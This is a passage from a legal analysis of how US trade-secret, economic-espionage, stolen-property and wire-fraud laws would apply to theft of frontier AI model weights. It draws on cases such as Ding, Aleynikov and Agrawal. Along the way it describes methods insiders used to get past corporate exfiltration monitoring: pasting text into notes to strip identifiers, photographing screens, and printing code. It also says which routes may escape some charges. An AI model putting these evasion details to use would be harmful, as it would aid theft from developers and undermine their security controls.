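Attempting or conspiring to steal a trade secret carries the same maximum penalty as stealing one. For an attempt, the defendant must intend to commit the theft and take a substantial step towards it. For a conspiracy, at least two people must agree to commit the theft and one of them must act to carry it out. An engineer caught halfway through transferring several terabytes could therefore face the same sentence as one who finishes.

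To prove attempt or conspiracy, the prosecutor does not have to show that there was a real secret. The leading decision is the Third Circuit's *United States v. Hsu* (1998). Prosecutors alleged that Hsu and others had tried to buy the process for making Taxol, a cancer drug, from an FBI agent posing as a technology broker. The defendants asked to see the full documents used in the operation so they could argue that the contents were not secret. The court held that this argument was no defence to either charge, because a person's guilt depends on the "circumstances as he believes them to be". Otherwise, the government would have to use real secrets in undercover operations and then show them to the people accused of trying to steal them.

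A developer would be very reluctant to bring its weights into a courtroom. After *Hsu*, the FBI could offer a suspected buyer a file of random numbers, and the developer would never have to hand over the real weights. Prosecutors who charge a completed theft must prove that the secret existed, but the judge can order that it be kept confidential during the trial.

The Seventh Circuit was more cautious in *United States v. Lange* (2002). It doubted that a seller's confusion about what a trade secret is could make selling public information a substantial step towards theft. It didn't have to settle the point, since Lange had real secrets. *Hsu* is also little help in prosecuting an ideological leaker. It removes the need for a real secret, but a person charged with an attempt must still have intended someone to benefit economically.

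### Prosecutions of insiders

Prosecutors have used section 1832 against several engineers who took software and hardware designs. The best-known defendant is Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars. He downloaded more than 14,000 files before leaving in early 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. In 2019 a grand jury indicted him on 33 counts of theft and attempted theft. He pleaded guilty to one count, for taking a document that tracked the project's weekly progress, and in August 2020 was sentenced to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had begun serving the sentence.

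Apple's car project led to three prosecutions. In 2018, the engineer Xiaolang Zhang told Apple of plans to join XMotors, a Chinese electric carmaker, and agents arrested Zhang at San Jose airport. Zhang had downloaded a 25-page document containing a circuit board design. Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022, and was sentenced to 120 days in prison and ordered to repay the victim about $147,000. Agents arrested a second engineer, Jizhong Chen, in January 2019 before a planned trip to China. Chen pleaded not guilty.

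The case of the third Apple engineer, Weibao Wang, is the closest of the three to the theft of a working AI system, because the charges include theft of source code for the car's self-driving software. Agents searched the family home in 2018, and Wang flew to China that night. Prosecutors did not announce the charges until 2023. Section 1832 applies to acts abroad if the offender is an American or if any act to further the theft took place in the United States. Prosecutors can therefore charge someone like Wang, but the section does not bring that person back for trial.

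Chenguang Gong received one of the longer sentences, 46 months, after pleading guilty to one count of trade secret theft, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California reported in *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Gong worked briefly in 2023 for a Los Angeles-area company that designs sensors for detecting missiles, and copied more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices, more than 1,800 of them after accepting a job with a competitor. Gong had also applied several times to Chinese government programmes that recruit foreign experts. Prosecutors described the theft as part of a long pattern of stealing American technology to benefit China's military, but the conviction was for ordinary trade secret theft. The files were blueprints and had nothing to do with machine learning.

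The 2026 case against three Silicon Valley engineers also has a foreign connection but no espionage charge. *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (Notter, 2026) describes it as a case about stealing secrets to benefit Iran, but the grand jury's charges are narrower. The *Indictment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contains thirteen counts under section 1832 and one of obstruction, with none under section 1831. It alleges that Samaneh Ghandali and her sister, Soroor Ghandali, sent more than 335 Google files to a foreign messaging service, and that the sisters and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, passed secrets to one another while working for different chip companies.

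The files that the defendants allegedly opened in Iran belonged to another company, not to Google. The night before the couple flew there in December 2023, someone used Samaneh's phone to take about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen, which showed his employer's chip designs. Photographing a screen doesn't trigger the software that companies use to detect file transfers. The grand jury alleged an economic benefit to people other than the owners, and gave the example that the defendants had opened one company's secrets while working for a competitor. Prosecutors may have thought this easier to prove than a benefit to the Iranian government. No outcome appears to have been reported, and the charges remain accusations.

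Part of the Google material resembles the output of a dangerous-capability evaluation. It included threat models, attack plans and pre-manufacture tests of a phone processor's security. The grand jury alleged that these documents had independent economic value because Google's competitors did not know their contents. A competitor can use an attack plan for a processor to make its own processor more secure. Most findings about biological weapons would have a less obvious commercial use.

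Sentences in these cases have been well below the ten-year maximum, and some defendants have avoided prison. Varun Gupta, who took thousands of files from Intel to a new job at Microsoft, received probation and a fine in 2025. Notter writes that prosecutors are most likely to prosecute cases that involve a foreign government, another threat to national security or very large losses. Stealing frontier weights would probably meet at least one of these conditions, even if the thief only took them to another American company.

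As of early December 2026, no prosecution appears to have concerned the weights of a frontier model. The material in Linwei Ding's case was about the infrastructure for training and running models. A judge has since acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the theft conviction, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

The case closest to the inner workings of a frontier laboratory is against an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of intercepting oral communications, which does not require proof of a trade secret. Prosecutors have since alleged that the engineer also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI employee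 who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They could add a charge under section 1832 if those files contained trade secrets. Combs (2026) reports in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* that the engineer is out on bond.

### What a stolen model is worth at sentencing

The value of the secret strongly affects the sentence. Federal judges start from the Sentencing Guidelines, which they must consult but need not follow. The Guidelines give each offence a level and recommend a range of months in prison for that level. Trade secret theft starts at level 6, and the level rises with the loss the defendant caused or intended, whichever is greater. Under the Sentencing Commission's 2015 table, a loss of more than $65 million adds 24 levels, for a total of 30. For a first offender, level 30 means 97 to 121 months, which is about the maximum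 for a single count.

RAND's estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4 would be enough to reach level 30. For a judge sentencing on one count, it would therefore hardly matter whether a newer model was worth $200 million or $20 billion. It matters far more whether the judge counts the cost of training at all. If no loss can be proved, the offence stays at level 6, for which the Guidelines recommend zero to six months before any other adjustments.

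The Guidelines let a judge estimate the loss from the secret's market value, from what it cost to develop, or from how much value it lost because of the crime. Frontier weights have no ordinary market price because developers sell access to their best models and keep the weights. Development cost is easier to find in the company's accounts, but the judge has to decide whether to count only the final training run or also the failed experiments and salaries that came before it. The loss in value depends on what the thief did. If the copy is found before the start-up launches a product, the developer may have lost almost nothing. If the leaker posts the weights, the developer may lose most of what the model could still have earned, though that amount shrinks quickly as newer models appear.

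*United States v. Pu* (2016) suggests that a court can't simply treat development cost as the victim's loss at sentencing. Yihao Pu took trading software and data from two financial firms, used some of it to trade, and lost about $40,000. The judge put the firms' loss at roughly $12 million, the cost of developing the material, and sentenced Pu to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit set the sentence aside because the judge had not found that Pu caused or intended a loss of that size. The firms still had their software, and there was no evidence that Pu had sold it.

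On that reasoning, the departing engineer's lawyer would argue that the developer still has its model and has lost few customers, if any. The prosecutor would reply that the engineer meant the start-up to compete with the developer, and would try to estimate the sales the start-up hoped to win. The leaker would find it harder to argue that the loss was small, because the leaker set out to give the model to everybody. If a court did decide that section 1832 covers the leaker, the Guidelines could recommend a longer sentence for the leaker than for the engineer who stole the weights to make money.

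Past cases have produced very different figures for the same theft. Google's sister company Waymo sought about $1.86 billion in its civil suit against Uber over the files Levandowski took, and settled in 2018 for Uber shares worth about $245 million. In the criminal case, Levandowski's plea agreement put the loss at no more than $1.5 million because the plea covered only one document. Prosecutors said Gong's employer had secrets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but the court ordered Gong to pay $77,408 in restitution and a $100,000 fine.

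## Economic espionage and the case of Linwei Ding

When a thief takes a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, prosecutors can charge economic espionage under section 1831. Each count carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 under section 1832, and a fine of up to $5 million for an individual. Prosecutors use section 1831 much less often, and they need approval from senior Justice Department officials to charge it. The link to the foreign government is usually the hardest part to prove. In the case of Linwei Ding, a jury found such a link in January 2026, but the judge rejected that finding in August.

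### What prosecutors must prove

Sections 1831 and 1832 forbid the same acts, and both protect only trade secrets. Section 1831 requires the prosecutor to prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. Unlike section 1832, it does not require proof that the defendant meant anyone to benefit economically or expected the owner to be harmed. The secret also does not have to relate to a product or service in commerce, so section 1831 covers a model built purely for research.

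A foreign agent is an officer, employee or other representative of a foreign government. A foreign instrumentality is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. State-owned companies usually qualify, but a private company does not qualify merely because it is based abroad. The senators who managed the bill in 1996 explained that "substantially" meant materially or significantly. They cared about whether the government directed the company's activities in practice, and did not want a mechanical test based on shareholdings.

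The instrumentality test is hard to apply to Chinese AI companies. Many have private owners but also take money from local governments, and a 2017 law obliges all Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. If that duty were enough, every company in China would be an instrumentality and the word "substantially" would have no effect. A prosecutor therefore needs evidence about the particular company, or evidence that the thief knew the company would pass the secret to the state.

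Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria in 2025 to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. The argument had some support in the 1996 debates, where the bill's managers said that officials should not use the section against foreign companies without evidence of government sponsorship or coordination. Chhabria held that the text contains no such requirement, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*. He also held that the thief need not have disclosed the secret to anyone, and that the benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical. Helping a foreign army plan its operations with stolen model weights would therefore count as a benefit, even if nobody made money from them.

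Chhabria did require that the benefit go to the Chinese government, and not only to China as a country or to Ding. He thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to help the government rather than profit from an opportunity it offered, but he let prosecutors try to prove it.

### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. He took material about the hardware and software in these data centres, but no model weights. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the material into seven categories. They cover the design of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, the design of its machines built around graphics chips it buys, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and, in the last two categories, a network card that moves data quickly between machines. A competitor with these documents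 would know more about how to build a data centre for training models, but would still have to train its own model.

Ding was allowed to read the documents but not to take them home. He copied their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Google monitored and logged file transfers, but a security manager told the jury that pasting the text removed the information identifying it as Google's, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. This method works for documents and diagrams, but not for model weights, which can be several terabytes in size.

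Published figures for the theft range from 105 documents to 14,000 files because they count different things. Early accounts put the uploads at more than 500 files, and the 2025 indictment put them at more than 1,000. By the trial, the government counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. A press account of 14,000 files probably confused files with pages. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets, and the charges concerned only those. The Justice Department's figure of more than 2,000 pages probably refers to the same 105 documents.

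In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent that winter in China helping Rongshu raise money. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, which planned to make software for running large groups of AI chips. A Beijing start-up programme called MiraclePlus invested in return for a seven per cent stake. Ding did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office so that he seemed to be at work.

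In December 2023, Google detected Ding uploading more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. That month he also downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own laptop, booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, and searched its records of his network activity. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before the flight.

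### Whether the documents were secrets

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft. The February 2025 indictment replaced these with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of documents. Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents were not trade secrets, an argument that would have defeated all 14 counts if the jury had accepted it.

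Ding's lawyers first attacked Google's security. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that they claimed more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents Ding copied. They also called Google's confidentiality labels incoherent, citing a cartoon marked "Confidential". The indictment alleged that only staff whose jobs required it could see the trade secrets. Both statements could be true, since most of what Ding copied was not among the 105 documents alleged to contain trade secrets.

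The defence also disputed that the information was secret or valuable. In their opening statement, the lawyers said Google had described much of the technology in published patents (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). They compared each document to one piece of a large puzzle, worth little without the billions of dollars Google had spent on the rest. Their technical expert testified that nobody could reproduce Google's system from the files. A computer science professor from MIT testified for the prosecution that the technology was not public and was extremely valuable.

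On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. In June, Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or sold the files, but this did not change the outcome.

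These defences would be weaker in a case about frontier weights. Far fewer people should have access to the weights than could open Google's design documents, no patent discloses them, and they are nearly all that someone would need to reproduce the model.

### Why the espionage convictions failed

A defendant must have the guilty intent when committing the forbidden act. The indictment placed all seven espionage counts between June 2022 and 17 April 2023, when Ding was uploading the documents. The government's evidence that he wanted to help the Chinese state dated from the following autumn.

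In November 2023, Ding circulated a presentation that quoted Chinese government policies on AI. In December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China to have computing power at an international level. A Zhisuan memo from the same month described plans to sell services to government agencies and universities. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that the trial evidence showed that he intended to help two state-controlled entities by assisting with an AI supercomputer and collaborating on custom chips.

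Prosecutors asked the judge to let the jury infer that Ding had planned from the start to seek state partners, because he ended up doing so. Chhabria called that inference "too great a leap". Juries often infer an earlier intention from later conduct, and may well conclude that a man selling stolen paintings stole them to sell. But in 2022 Ding already had another motive, which was to get a better job and then start a company.

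The government also relied on the December 2023 download, made after Ding had begun looking for state partners. Chhabria doubted that moving stolen files from a cloud account to a laptop was a new theft. At a hearing in June, he told prosecutors that they had never presented the download to the jury as a separate theft, Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports. The prosecutors replied that the uploads and the download were different means of committing the same crime.

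The prosecutors' position has more support in the statute than the judge's remarks suggest. Section 1831 separately forbids downloading a trade secret without authorisation and possessing one known to be stolen. In *United States v. Chung* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Chhabria, upheld the conviction of a Boeing engineer for possessing trade secrets intending to benefit China. Agents had found more than 300,000 pages of Boeing documents in his house. A person possesses a file for as long as he keeps it, so the government could have tried to prove that Ding still possessed the documents in December 2023 and had the necessary intent then. But the period covered by the counts had ended in April, and a court cannot uphold a conviction on a theory that prosecutors did not put to the jury.

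Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August 2026. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he also questioned the evidence from the autumn. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were part of the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. At most, he wrote, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

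This second point could matter more in future cases than the dates. A government that buys a better supercomputer benefits from it, and a supplier normally knows that. In 2025 Chhabria himself had found that Ding's intent to provide services directly to government bodies was enough for an indictment. The difference may be how far the plan had gone. Law360 quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Adams and Brown (2026), two defence lawyers, conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof of foreign benefit. A thief with no working product and no state customer can hardly know that a government will benefit, though he may still intend it.

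An earlier case ended similarly. In 2007, customs officers at a Chicago airport stopped Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer, with more than 1,000 company documents and a one-way ticket to Beijing. She had also been working for a company that developed telecommunications technology for the Chinese army. In 2012 a judge convicted her of trade secret theft but acquitted her of economic espionage, because prosecutors had not proved that she meant to benefit the Chinese government. The theft counts survived in both cases, which is a good reason for prosecutors to charge the two crimes together.

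### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Receiving less than a full year may matter to Ding, a Chinese national, because immigration law treats many theft offences as grounds for near-automatic deportation if the sentence is a year or more.

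If the judge had treated Google's development costs as the loss, the Sentencing Guidelines could have recommended a term of eight years or more. A sentence this short means he either found a much smaller loss or went far below the recommended range. Such a sentence does little to deter an engineer who expects to become rich abroad.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding. They were Zhisuan; the firm that runs MiraclePlus; two of its investment funds; and a partnership that one of the funds owns. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. That could hurt a venture capital firm, but it does little to Zhisuan if its investors and customers are in China.

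The sanctions are based on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on 5 January 2023. It covers foreign persons who knowingly engage in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets after that date. Ding's uploads continued until May 2023, so part of his copying came after the Act became law. His acquittal on the espionage counts was no obstacle, because the Act doesn't require a benefit to a foreign government and officials can use it without proving anything to a jury. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), officials had first used the Act in February 2026 against a Russian businessman and two companies, one of them a broker known as Operation Zero that deals in ways of breaking into software.

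China's commerce ministry objected the next day and promised unspecified "necessary measures", as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. The article also says the Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittal. Prosecutors normally cannot appeal against an acquittal, but they can when a judge has set aside a jury's guilty verdict, because winning would restore that verdict without a second trial. They must persuade the appeals court that a rational juror could have convicted Ding on the evidence. Ding is appealing against the theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. No court appears to have decided either appeal by early December 2026.

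### Reaching defendants abroad

Ding was living in California when the FBI arrested him. Section 1837 extends the trade secret laws to conduct abroad by citizens, permanent residents and American organisations. It also covers conduct abroad by anyone else if an act in furtherance of the offence took place in the United States, so it can apply to a foreigner who has never visited the country.

Section 1837 also applies to civil claims. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera*, the appeals court held that the Chinese company's marketing of its radios at American trade shows was an act in furtherance of the offense, because the radios contained the stolen code. By the same reasoning, a foreign laboratory that stole weights overseas and then sold American customers access to the model could face a claim in an American court.

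A charge that the law allows may still be very hard to bring to trial. The Pangang Group was the first Chinese state-owned company that prosecutors charged with economic espionage. They alleged that it had paid Walter Liew, an engineer in California, about $28 million under contracts for DuPont's secret method of making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. A grand jury indicted Liew in 2011, and in 2014 a court convicted and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors charged Pangang and three subsidiaries in 2012, but their trial did not start until 7 July 2026.

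Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) describes the preliminary disputes that caused much of the delay. Criminal procedure required the government to deliver a summons, but the companies had no office in the United States that could accept one. The trial court repeatedly rejected attempts to serve an American affiliate instead. The problem helped prompt a 2016 rule change that made it easier to serve foreign organisations. The companies then claimed the immunity from prosecution that foreign states have, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that claim in 2021 and again in 2025.

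The immunity rulings help prosecutors in later cases. A company counts as an instrumentality under the immunity statute only if the foreign state directly owns a majority of it, whereas substantial control or sponsorship is enough under section 1831. A company can therefore meet the test for an espionage charge without qualifying for immunity.

On 13 July, six days into the trial, the Justice Department dropped the case "with prejudice", which means that it cannot bring the charges again. The department gave no reason, so the dismissal doesn't show that the evidence was weak or that the law failed. But the prosecution had lasted 14 years, even though the defendant hired lawyers and came to court. A conviction would have led to a fine, which an American court can collect only from property within its reach.

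Individual foreign officers are easier to punish if they travel. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain jet engine secrets from an engineer at GE Aviation who was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he came to meet the engineer, and Belgium extradited him. A jury convicted him of attempted economic espionage, among other charges, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. He went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

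### The foreign intruder and the recruited insider

The foreign intruder who copies a developer's weights commits economic espionage on almost any reading of section 1831. The intruder works for a foreign state and steals the weights for its use, so there is no gap between theft and intention like the one that made the Ding case fail. If the developer's servers are in the United States, the copying presumably involves an act there. This is less clear if an American developer keeps the weights in a data centre abroad, for example in the Gulf, and a foreigner breaks in from a third country. Unless the intruder also went through American machines, a court might find that no act in furtherance of the theft took place in the United States.

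The greater obstacle is arresting the accused. In 2014 a grand jury indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies, on charges that included economic espionage, but none has appeared in an American court. An indictment can still make foreign travel risky for the accused and give the government a public basis for sanctions, but it does not recover stolen weights.

The intruder also takes capability findings, which section 1831 protects only if they are trade secrets. A finding without commercial value would not qualify, even if prosecutors proved that it was of great military use to the intruder's government.

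The section is harder to apply to an insider whom a foreign government recruits after the files are copied. Suppose that an engineer copies the weights in March, intending to take them to an American start-up, and that a foreign intelligence officer offers to buy them in September. The copying was trade secret theft but not economic espionage, because the engineer had no foreign government in mind. If the engineer sends the weights to the officer in October, that is a separate forbidden act, and by then the engineer knows that a foreign government will benefit. Chhabria's objection to the December download should not apply, because the files have moved from the thief to a foreign state rather than between the thief's own devices.

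Prosecutors do not have to wait for the transfer. They could charge the engineer with conspiring with the officer, or with attempt once the engineer packs the drive for delivery. If the officer is really an FBI agent, only the attempt charge is available, because the agent never truly agreed to the crime. The weakest case is against an engineer who has only begun to think about selling the weights to a foreign state. *Chung* suggests that keeping the files with that intention is enough, if prosecutors charge the right dates and explain the theory to the jury.

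Recruiters often hide whom they work for. Xu used a false name, introduced himself as a member of a provincial science association, and invited his targets to give paid talks at a university. An engineer who believes that the buyer is a private consultancy neither intends nor knows that a government will benefit, and so is not guilty under section 1831. Section 1832 would still apply, because the engineer intended the consultancy or someone else to profit.

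Section 1831 might also apply to someone who leaks weights for ideological reasons, whose lack of a profit motive makes it doubtful that section 1832 applies. It is enough that the leaker knows a foreign government will benefit, and the benefit need not be economic. Someone who posts frontier weights for anyone to download can be practically certain that foreign governments will take a copy. The defence would answer that Congress was targeting espionage, and that on this reading almost anyone who published a militarily useful trade secret would be a spy. No prosecutor seems to have tried the argument against someone who released a secret publicly. A judge who shared Chhabria's view of the link to a foreign government would probably want evidence that the leaker had a particular government in mind.

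## Whether copied information is property: stolen goods and wire fraud

Sections 1831 and 1832 protect only trade secrets, and section 1832 also requires that the thief intended someone to benefit economically. Prosecutors have two older federal laws with neither requirement. The National Stolen Property Act of 1934 punishes people who move stolen goods across state or national borders. The wire fraud statute of 1952 punishes people who use electronic communications to cheat others out of money or property. Either law might cover an ideological leaker who gives weights away, but only if the copied weights count as property. Someone who copies a file leaves the owner with everything it had before except control over who else has the file.

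### Stolen goods

The National Stolen Property Act, section 2314 of the criminal code, applies to anyone who transports, transmits or transfers "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" worth at least $5,000 across a border, knowing they were stolen. The maximum sentence is ten years, the same as under section 1832. The leaker's motive is irrelevant, but a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that model weights are goods.

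The Supreme Court made that difficult in *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Paul Dowling sold bootleg Elvis Presley records without permission from the songs' copyright owners. Prosecutors argued that this made the records stolen goods, but Dowling had not stolen the records or the materials in them. The Court held that the goods transported must be the same ones taken from the owner, so the thief must have physically taken something. A copyright infringer does not take physical control of the copyright or wholly deprive the owner of its use. The Court added that a stolen object can count as goods even if most of its value comes from something intangible.

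For a few years, it was unclear whether *Dowling* also protected people who steal confidential files. In *United States v. Riggs* (1990), a judge in Chicago held that a telephone company's text file about its emergency-call system could be goods, even though it existed only on computers. Craig Neidorf, a student, had published part of the file in an electronic newsletter for hackers. The company valued the file at nearly $80,000, but prosecutors dropped the case against him during the trial after the defence showed that anyone could buy similar information from the company for about $13. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*, now archived, cites *Riggs* and suggests that a court might apply the Act to stolen information if someone puts the information into a tangible object before the transport is complete.

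Appeals courts have since taken a narrower view. The Tenth Circuit held in *United States v. Brown* (1991) that a computer program is intangible and so cannot be goods by itself. In *United States v. Stafford* (1998), the Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind judges in Chicago, said the same of codes that truckers use to collect money at truck stops. It reasoned that the codes were "simply sequences of digits", which is also true of model weights. The First Circuit noted in *United States v. Martin* (2000) that the Act applies if the thief also takes a tangible item, even one that would be worthless without the information.

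### Uploaded code and printed code

Two thefts of code by bank employees in New York, both begun in June 2009, show that the legal outcome can depend on whether the employee took a tangible item.

Sergey Aleynikov wrote code for Goldman Sachs's high-frequency trading system, which buys and sells securities within fractions of a second. A start-up called Teza offered him more than $1 million a year, over twice his salary, to help build its own system. On his last day at Goldman, Aleynikov encrypted more than 500,000 lines of source code and uploaded them to a server in Germany. He downloaded the code at home in New Jersey and later took part of it to Chicago on a laptop and a flash drive. FBI agents arrested him when he flew back. A jury convicted him under sections 2314 and 1832, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

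Aleynikov won his appeal against both convictions in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). On the charge under the National Stolen Property Act, the court held that the code had to be goods when it was stolen. Aleynikov took nothing physical from Goldman, and later saving the code on his own flash drive did not turn it into stolen goods. The government pointed out that Congress had added the words "transmits" and "transfers" to the Act in 1988, but the court said Congress did this to cover electronic transfers of money, which the Act lists separately from goods. The court accepted that the code was worth far more than any disk that might hold it, but declined to "stretch or update statutory words" for the digital age. It did not decide what would happen if an employee took the company's own disk or thumb drive.

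Samarth Agrawal worked on a similar system at the French bank Société Générale. The bank's computers blocked copying to disks, so he pasted the code into Word documents, printed more than a thousand pages and took them home to New Jersey. A hedge fund, Tower Research Capital, offered him more than $500,000 plus a share of the profits to build copies of the bank's systems. He was sentenced to three years, and the Second Circuit upheld his convictions in *United States v. Agrawal* (2013). The paper belonged to the bank, and Agrawal had carried it across a state line. The judges conceded that there might be little moral difference between the two men, but Congress had chosen to protect tangible property.

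Agrawal also argued that the code had no market. Goods must be things that people ordinarily buy and sell, and the Second Circuit had held in 1971 that stolen FBI documents did not qualify. The court answered Agrawal that a black market is enough. A witness had described a financial institution that bought a whole hedge fund to get its trading system, and the jury could infer that Tower was in effect buying the code by hiring Agrawal.

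### How Congress and New York responded

Aleynikov's trade secret conviction failed because Goldman used its trading system only internally and never meant to sell or license it, which at that time put the code outside section 1832. Judge Guido Calabresi joined the decision but doubted that Congress had meant to exempt conduct like Aleynikov's and hoped it would say so clearly.

Congress did so the same year with the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012, which widened section 1832 to cover secrets behind products and services that a company uses in commerce but does not sell. It did not change the definition of goods in section 2314 or remove the economic benefit requirement from section 1832. The amendment therefore covers an employee who takes secret software to a competitor, as Aleynikov did, but not one who uploads it for ideological reasons.

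After Aleynikov had spent about a year in federal prison, New York prosecutors charged him again, this time under a 1960s state law that makes it a felony to make a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material with intent to appropriate its use. A jury convicted him on one count in 2015. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but an appeals court reinstated it, and New York's highest court agreed in *People v. Aleynikov* (2018). That court reasoned that although an idea is intangible, copying it onto a hard drive physically changes the drive, so the copy on the German server was tangible.

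The state and federal decisions are consistent because section 2314 requires the stolen thing to be tangible when the thief takes it, while the New York law requires the thief's copy to be tangible. Anyone who uploads model weights to a server makes a tangible copy.

The New York law may also cover an ideological leaker more easily than section 1832 does. A person can "appropriate" something by helping someone else to control it permanently, which is roughly what the leaker wants to do for everybody. Aleynikov argued that he had not tried to deprive Goldman of its code permanently, but the court held that intending to keep control of his own copy was enough. However, the maximum sentence is four years, and some of the conduct must take place in New York. California, where several frontier developers are based, has its own trade secret theft law, which applies to someone who takes a secret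 for another person's use and does not mention economic benefit.

Some capability findings could also count as secret scientific material. The New York definition covers records of a scientific or technical process, and specifically mentions cultures and micro-organisms. A transcript with a working procedure for growing a pathogen easily fits that part of the definition. The material must also give its holder an advantage over "competitors or other persons" who lack it. That wording covers more than commercial competition, but an evaluator that never intends to use the procedure might struggle to identify its advantage.

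### Weights sent over a network and weights carried on a drive

Under *Aleynikov*, neither a foreign intruder who copies weights over a network nor an ideological leaker who uploads them steals goods, however much the weights are worth.

The departing engineer is in a worse legal position after leaving with the weights copied onto one of the developer's own drives. The drive is a tangible item that belongs to the developer, and under *Martin* it doesn't matter that an empty drive costs little. The weights are worth far more than $5,000, and a rival that would pay for them provides the market.

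The outcome is less certain if the engineer brings a drive from home. A prosecutor would argue that the weights, like Agrawal's printed code, were in tangible form when they left the building. The defence would reply that Agrawal took the bank's paper, whereas the engineer owns the drive and took only information from the developer. The defence seems to have the better argument, because Dowling's records were tangible too, but he had not stolen them from the copyright owners. An engineer could therefore avoid this charge by buying a drive for a few hundred dollars, an odd result that follows from the wording of the Act.

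The drive must also cross a state or national border. An engineer who takes it from one office in San Francisco to another has not transported anything in interstate commerce. An upload will often cross a state line, but it involves no goods. The Act is therefore most useful against someone who carries the developer's own hardware out of the state or country.

Capability findings are short enough to print, unlike the weights of a frontier model, which would fill hundreds of millions of pages per terabyte. If an evaluator's employee prints a transcript at work and takes it to another state, the paper is tangible property, as it was in *Agrawal*. The prosecutor would still need evidence of a market and a value of $5,000. Such evidence should be available for a transcript that shows how to exploit an unknown flaw in popular software, because brokers buy such flaws. A method of producing a pathogen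 may have no regular buyers, and a memo showing that a developer ignored its own test results is closer to the stolen FBI documents.

### What counts as property in a wire fraud case

Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for trade secret theft. Under section 1343, the prosecutor must prove a scheme to obtain money or property through false or fraudulent pretences, representations or promises. The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant intended to defraud, that the deception was material (important enough to influence a decision), and that someone used an interstate or international communication to carry out the scheme. The property can be intangible and need not be a trade secret.

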